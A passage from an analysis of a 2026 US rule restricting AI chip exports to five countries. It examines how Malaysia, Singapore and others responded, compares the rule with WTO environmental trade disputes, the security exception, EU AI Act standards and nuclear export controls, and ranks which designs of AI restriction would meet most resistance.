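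### What Anwar refused

Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, sounded firmer in parliament the same day. He said Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but not similar limits on companies from China or anywhere else, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He had told President Trump the same thing at a recent meeting in Manila.

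The condition Anwar described does not appear in the rule's official summary, although his statement looks like a refusal to apply half of the rule. He said that chips American companies make in Malaysia could be exported only to the United States, whereas the November rule covers advanced chips going into Malaysia and who uses them there. He also referred to continuing negotiations and existing agreements, so he may have been describing a separate American demand, or he may have confused such a demand with the rule.

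His refusal is therefore narrower than the headlines suggest. He said Malaysia would not stop Chinese companies from investing in the country and producing chips for their own markets. He did not say Malaysia would help them rent Nvidia chips without a licence, and his trade ministry was telling data centres to follow the rule. Malaysia can hold both positions, at least until the United States asks it to turn away a Chinese investor.

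Anwar also said Malaysia had "no other choice" but to give way on American companies if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries, citing Nvidia and a US$15 billion project by Google. The United States was the largest foreign investor in the first nine months of the year, with about RM60 billion, compared with about RM38 billion from China.

### Singapore

Singapore is much richer than most of the G77 and depends heavily on its reputation as a safe place to do business. Its first statement, from two ministries on 16 November, was careful. Garekar reports that the ministries were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and American officials, and looking for ways to secure "trusted access" for Singapore companies. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that the government also defended the country as a "trusted international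 business hub" and said it did not condone companies using Singapore to evade other countries' laws.

The digital minister, Josephine Teo, repeated the request for trusted access the next day at a conference in San Francisco. Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, reports that Teo stressed how widely the two countries cooperate and how many American AI companies had set up in Singapore. By asking for trusted access, Singapore accepts that the United States will decide who gets the chips, and asks for its companies to be among those that do.

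In Singapore's sharpest complaint, its home affairs ministry said that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations of chip servers despite repeated requests. Like Johari's request for a list, this is an objection to the US government blaming other countries for weak enforcement while it holds much of the evidence.

### Brazil, Indonesia, Thailand and China

Brazil began by assessing the rule's impact. It is the only one of the five countries outside South-East Asia, where Megaspeed and the other companies in the news had built their data centres, so it has more reason than the others to ask why it is on the list. Indonesia's and Thailand's positions are less clear, and it would be a mistake to count either country as accepting or opposing the rule.

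China is the rule's target and has contested American chip controls from the start. It complained to the WTO in December 2022, two months after the first broad controls. None of the five countries on the new list has brought a similar complaint about this rule. The United States would defend the rule as a security measure, so a complaint would be decided under a different part of the GATT from the environmental cases.

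### What the wider coalitions have asked for

In a July 2026 statement, the G77 asked for technology transfer, finance and computing capacity but did not mention export controls. The statement predates the November rule, so it can't show what the group thinks of that rule. But the United States had by then been restricting AI chips for nearly four years, and had issued and withdrawn the Diffusion Rule, so the group could have objected to export controls if it had wanted to.

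BRICS, a smaller group of large emerging economies, includes Brazil, China and India. Indonesia joined in 2025, and Malaysia and Thailand became partner countries the same year. BRICS leaders issued statements on both environmental measures and AI before the chip rule. At their Kazan summit in October 2024, they rejected carbon border charges and due diligence requirements as protectionism under an environmental pretext. In July 2025 they called for fairer access to AI and a leading role for the UN in governing it.

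Two resolutions that China sponsored at the UN General Assembly give a better idea of how far other developing countries will follow it:

| | Peaceful uses of technology, December 2021 | AI capacity-building, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What it asks for | An end to undue restrictions on exports of technology for peaceful purposes | Help for developing countries to build and use AI |
| Result | 78 in favour, 53 against, 32 abstentions | Adopted without a vote |

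The 2021 resolution, on peaceful uses in the context of international security, concerns technology in general, not AI chips, but it is the closest the Assembly has come to condemning controls of this kind. The United States and most of its allies voted against it. Even if every vote in favour came from the G77, more than 50 of the group's 130-plus members opposed the text, abstained or did not vote. The Assembly passed a second version in 2022.

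More than 140 countries co-sponsored the 2024 resolution, which calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. A government could quote that phrase against the chip rule, but the text was vague enough that the United States, which imposes the controls, was one of the co-sponsors. Developing countries agree that they should have more computing power, but they have been much less united in accusing the United States of withholding it.

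### How much a few weeks can show

Several governments that opposed environmental measures at the WTO are so far bargaining over the US chip rule. They have asked for clarification, trusted access and information, and none of the five is known to have called the rule illegal.

The lack of a formal complaint by early December means very little, because governments rarely file one so soon. The four Asian shrimp exporters waited five months after the worldwide ban took effect, and Indonesia waited about nine months after the EU classed palm oil as high risk.

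The tone of the first responses is somewhat better evidence. Singapore challenged Austria's timber label at the GATT the month after the label took effect, but Malaysia took only two days to tell its companies to comply with the chip rule. Governments may be angrier in private than in public, particularly while negotiating with the United States about other things.

The five governments will find it harder to stay restrained if their companies' licence applications are delayed or refused. So far they have been reacting to the text of the rule, and hardly any of their companies can have received a licensing decision. If American officials take months to decide on a Malaysian company's chips while Microsoft or Google fills a nearby data centre with them, Malaysia will have a grievance much like the one it had over shrimp, when the United States gave other exporters far more time to comply.

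## Where the comparison with environmental trade measures holds and fails for AI

Applying the eight questions drawn from the shrimp rulings to the US chip rule of November 2026 shows that Malaysia and Brazil have some of the same grounds for complaint as the Asian exporters had about the shrimp ban. But a WTO panel might never ask those questions, because the United States would defend the rule as a security measure.

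### The shrimp checklist applied to chips

GATT Articles I and XI apply to exports as well as imports, so a licence that exporters need for Malaysia but not for the Philippines would probably breach both. The checklist then gives these results:

| Question | The chip rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Listed aim and a link to the harm? | It aims to stop military and cyber threats to the US, but Article XX does not list national security | Link only |
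| Covers the harmful goods and spares the rest? | Exempts recommendation systems, but covers companies in five countries that have no Chinese customers | Partly |
| Comparable limits at home? | US-headquartered companies need no five-country licence | Mostly no |
| Serious negotiations first? | In force three days after its release, with public comments afterwards | No sign of any |
| Accepts other methods? | No stated way for a country to leave the list by policing chips itself | Apparently not |
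| Similar, workable deadlines? | The same for all five countries; 90 days for data centres already serving Chinese companies | Equal but short |
| Similar help? | None announced with the rule | No |
| A fair hearing? | Licence applicants can answer a planned refusal and appeal; governments have no such procedure | Companies only |

The rule's weakest point is its preference for American companies, although their exemption depends on monthly reports, which subject them to some supervision (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule also treats the United States differently as a location. Its licences apply to exports and to transfers inside foreign countries, so they don't appear to cover chips installed in the United States. A cloud company might therefore need a licence to serve a Chinese customer from Johor but not from Virginia. American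 shrimpers, by contrast, had to follow the turtle rules at home.

The United States has a better justification for giving short notice of its chip rule than it had for its shrimp import restrictions. Six months' notice could have let Chinese customers fill data centres with chips before the rule took effect. The risk of stockpiling doesn't explain why the United States gives no credit for other governments' controls. Malaysia, for example, has required permits for re-exporting American AI chips since July 2025. Under the shrimp rulings, American officials would have had to consider whether such controls worked.

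### What the security exception allows

Article XXI of the GATT lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns arms or other goods that supply a military establishment, or is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". For decades the United States and some other countries argued that each government could decide for itself whether it met these conditions.

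A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a case between Ukraine and Russia. The panel's report, *Russia* (WTO, 2019), says that from January 2016 Russia stopped Ukraine from sending goods bound for Kazakhstan across their shared border by road or rail. Russia invoked Article XXI and argued that the panel therefore had no jurisdiction. The panel decided that it could check whether an emergency existed, and found that one did. It also reviewed whether Russia had explained its security interests well enough and whether the measures were plausibly related to them, according to *The WTO Panel Report on Article XXI* (Stewart and Noorbaloochi, 2019). The panel left it to Russia to judge whether the measures were necessary, a standard that the law firm Mayer Brown (2019) calls relatively lax. Russia won, and WTO members adopted the report that April.

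The United States lost under the same article in December 2022. It had imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium in 2018, citing national security, and China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained. According to *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023), the United States maintained that it alone could judge the matter, but argued in its closing statements that there was an emergency. The panel in China's case found that the tariffs were not "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations" (WTO 2022), and the panels in the other three cases agreed. The United States appealed the ruling in China's case to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear it (Kobayashi 2024, *United States — Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminium Products*).

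Chip controls would probably do better before a WTO panel than the steel tariffs did. Advanced chips have obvious military uses, and the United States has more hostile relations with China than it had with Norway. The United States might also invoke the clause on military supplies, though *The National Security Exception at the WTO* reports that governments have so far relied on the clause about emergencies. It is less clear whether requiring a licence for a Malaysian hospital's chips is plausibly related to a conflict with China. If there is good evidence that companies divert chips through Malaysia, a panel following the Russian case would probably accept the connection. It would have less reason to accept it for Brazil unless the United States produced similar evidence.

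The test does constrain governments somewhat. In 2020 a panel found that Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a broadcaster that pirated Qatari sports channels had no plausible connection to the two countries' quarrel. But Article XXI has no chapeau, so a government that passes the test does not have to show that it negotiated or that it treated every country alike.

China challenged the earlier chip controls at the WTO on 12 December 2022, when it requested consultations over chips, supercomputer items, chipmaking equipment and "their related services and technologies", according to USTR. Kanth (2022) reported in *Trade* that China accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security too far. A US trade spokesperson, quoted in PC Gamer's *China petitions WTO as more countries promise semiconductor sanctions*, replied that the WTO "is not the appropriate forum" for national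 security. The case appears to have gone no further than consultations. China has reasons not to hurry, since the United States could block any ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer functions. China also restricts its own rare earth exports on security grounds, so other countries could use a narrow reading of Article XXI against it.

### Why buyers are in a different position from sellers

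A country that cannot sell its shrimp in the United States can threaten to buy fewer American goods. Malaysia could make the same threat over chip restrictions, but even if buying less hurt American farmers, Malaysian companies would still have no chips in the meantime. Malaysia would do better to withhold something the chip industry needs. It does roughly 13% of the world's chip packaging and testing, which gives it some leverage, though using that leverage would put its own factories at risk.

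Industry interests are also partly reversed. American shrimpers wanted foreign shrimp kept out, whereas chip companies want to sell abroad. China accounted for 29% of global chip sales in 2023, according to the American chip industry's association (SIA 2024). That figure includes ordinary chips that the controls don't affect, but it helps explain why Nvidia has lobbied against restrictions.

American cloud companies are more likely to benefit, since their local competitors in the five countries must wait for licences. SemiAnalysis, a research company, has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The figure doesn't measure how much of that business will go to American companies instead, and there is no good evidence that these companies asked for the exemption. Microsoft publicly opposed the country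 caps in the earlier AI Diffusion Rule, even though that rule favoured companies like it.

AI developers are closer to DeSombre's alliance of campaigners and producers. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, supported strict chip controls in 2025 on security grounds, and those controls also slow its Chinese competitors. As with the shrimpers, the company's commercial interest doesn't prove that it is insincere.

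Developing countries don't all want the same thing either. India is not on the list of five, so investors might move projects there from Malaysia. Several Gulf states have negotiated large chip purchases directly with the United States. These governments have little reason to join a complaint that could lose them access.

China complicates any coalition further. It is the target of the controls and often negotiates alongside the G77, but it also wants to sell its own chips. The Chinese government has pressed its technology companies to buy Huawei processors instead of Nvidia's, according to Asia Times. American controls also protect Huawei from its strongest competitor. A Chinese supplier would help Malaysia bargain with the United States, but Malaysia could lose American investment if it relied on one. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using Huawei chips,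 and the minister's office retracted the remarks the next day.

### Security, safety and commercial advantage

Governments can give three different reasons for restricting AI chips, and each implies a different design:

- **Security against a rival** means denying computing power to a particular country's army, spies or technology companies. Such a rule can reasonably single out that country.
- **Safety for everyone** means preventing dangerous AI whoever builds it. Such a rule should cover the government's own companies too.
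- **Commercial advantage** means keeping sales, investment or scarce chips for domestic companies. It needs no security reason at all.

The stated reasons for the November rule mainly concern security, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security also says that the United States wants the world to adopt American technology, which is a commercial aim as well as a strategic one.

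An earlier rule mixed the reasons more thoroughly. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January and opened the way for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip slightly newer than the H100. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security.) Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such exports, but would now consider each application on its merits. The conditions for this review serve different purposes:

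| Condition | What it mainly serves |
|---|---|
| The buyer screens its customers, and the exporter lists certain remote users | Security |
| An independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips | Security, and collecting a tariff |
| Shipments to China stay at or below 50% of those to American customers | Keeping the American lead |
| Exports do not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them | American customers' supply |

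If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, for example, it could ship no more than 300,000 to China. The security argument for this cap is that it preserves an American lead in computing power. But none of the conditions concerns the safety of the models that Chinese companies train on the chips.

The tariff makes the mixture more obvious. On 14 January President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of chips of this class, with exemptions for uses such as American data centres. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips that go to the United States for testing before export to China incur the tariff. At an invented price of $30,000 a chip, the government would collect $7,500. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but this import tariff raises money from sales to China.

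Paying $7,500 does not make a chip less dangerous. If the government argued that it had already judged the H200 safe enough to sell and was only taking a share of the proceeds, it would be harder to explain why a Malaysian company also needs a licence for one. Under the January rule, a Chinese company could ask for case-by-case review of chips for Shanghai, but officials would still presume refusal if it wanted them for its data centre in Singapore. Exporting governments found similar inconsistencies in environmental measures and used them to argue that the stated aim was not the real one.

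This mixing weakens safety claims most, because other countries that accept them have to give up something for a common benefit. Malaysia might accept a limit that also applied in Virginia, but it has less reason to accept one if the United States sells exceptions to its own main rival.

### Controls on models

A government that wants to control a model has to decide whether to restrict the file or its use. In 2009 and 2014 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. It took a similar view of software that foreigners used on an American server without downloading it. The November rule narrows this gap in the controls on remote use by restricting chip shipments according to how the data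 centre will use the chips.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled model weights directly. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) could have extended this control to a powerful enough model trained abroad on controlled American chips, including later modified versions. An Indonesian laboratory might therefore have needed American permission to send its own model to Brazil. Companies headquartered in allied countries were exempt for most destinations if they stored the weights securely. The control has been dropped, but a similar one would revive the complaint about being governed from abroad.

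Trade law has no settled category for AI models. Weights on a disk look like a good, but WTO members have argued since the 1990s about how to classify downloaded digital products. Using a model over the internet looks more like a service, which would fall under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). The difference matters because GATT Article XI forbids most export restrictions on goods, while GATS mainly protects foreign companies that supply services. If the United States barred a Brazilian hospital from using an American model, Brazil would probably have a weak case under GATS because the hospital would be a customer, not a supplier. GATS also has its own security exception.

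Companies also restrict access to AI. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies from using its services if they were more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve, such as China. As with a supermarket's rules for the bananas it buys, WTO law mostly does not cover such terms unless a government is behind them.

### Safety standards for imported AI

AI product standards are much closer to the environmental cases, because they can shut foreign sellers out of a market. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that supplies AI systems in the EU, wherever it is based. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, need documentation, human oversight and an assessment that they meet the rules. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Developers whose models took more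 than 10²⁵ operations to train have further safety and security duties.

Some of these requirements are process-based, so a chatbot may fail them even if it gives the same answers as one that passes, because its developer didn't keep the required records. A small Kenyan company would also find the paperwork harder to afford than Google would. An approved outside body must assess some systems, and the EU accepts foreign bodies only from countries it has an agreement with, which are mostly rich. If such requirements became a common reason for rejecting foreign AI, developing countries would have a complaint much like Indonesia's about palm oil certificates.

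The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade (TBT) in 2021, which gave other members a chance to comment. The TBT Agreement covers goods, so it would fit an AI-controlled medical device well but fits a chatbot on a distant server poorly. The Act is not known to have led to a WTO dispute. American companies and officials have been among its loudest foreign critics, probably because they have the most sales to lose. Developing countries may object more once they export more AI products. The charge of protectionism would depend on whether European developers faced the same requirements in practice.

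### The nuclear bargain

Controls on nuclear technology offer a closer precedent for withholding a dangerous good. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted international inspections. In return, Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promised cooperation. The countries that already had weapons also agreed to pursue disarmament.

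In 1974 India, which had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreeing on common export controls. Many developing countries objected that a group they did not belong to was restricting technology that the treaty had promised them. They objected again in 2008, when the group, at American urging, exempted India even though India still had not joined the treaty. But nearly all of them stayed in the treaty, accepting its ban on spreading nuclear weapons while contesting how suppliers applied the controls.

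AI has no bargain comparable to the nuclear one. Governments that accept chip controls get no treaty right to peaceful computing, and the United States has not promised to limit its own use in return. An AI bargain would also be harder to police because inspectors can measure enriched uranium, but the same chips can run a hospital's software one day and train a dangerous model the next. Trade law also treats the two differently, since Article XXI mentions nuclear materials but not computing.

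### Which designs would meet most resistance

No government has tried most of the possible designs for AI restrictions, so this ranking is an inference from the environmental and nuclear cases. Developing countries would probably resist a rule most strongly if it named them, took effect at once, exempted the importing or exporting power's own companies and raised money for that power's treasury. They would resist even more if that power threatened to restrict their other exports, as the November rule does. Their governments might keep bargaining quietly while they expected licences, but a long series of refusals would give them less to lose by objecting together.

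A rule aimed narrowly at military users would probably meet less resistance outside the target country. A safety rule would probably also meet less resistance if it set the same computing threshold for everyone, including American companies at home, and let any data centre qualify through inspections. Other countries would accept the safety rule more readily if they had help with the inspections, a firm promise of access and a say in setting the threshold. Product standards would meet moderate resistance, depending on whether regulators accepted foreign tests and whether small companies could afford them.

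The least contested design may not be the most effective. Inspecting every large data centre takes time and trained staff, and a government that fears a rival will soon build a dangerous model may not wait. It could impose an emergency restriction with an end date and negotiate a permanent rule in the meantime.
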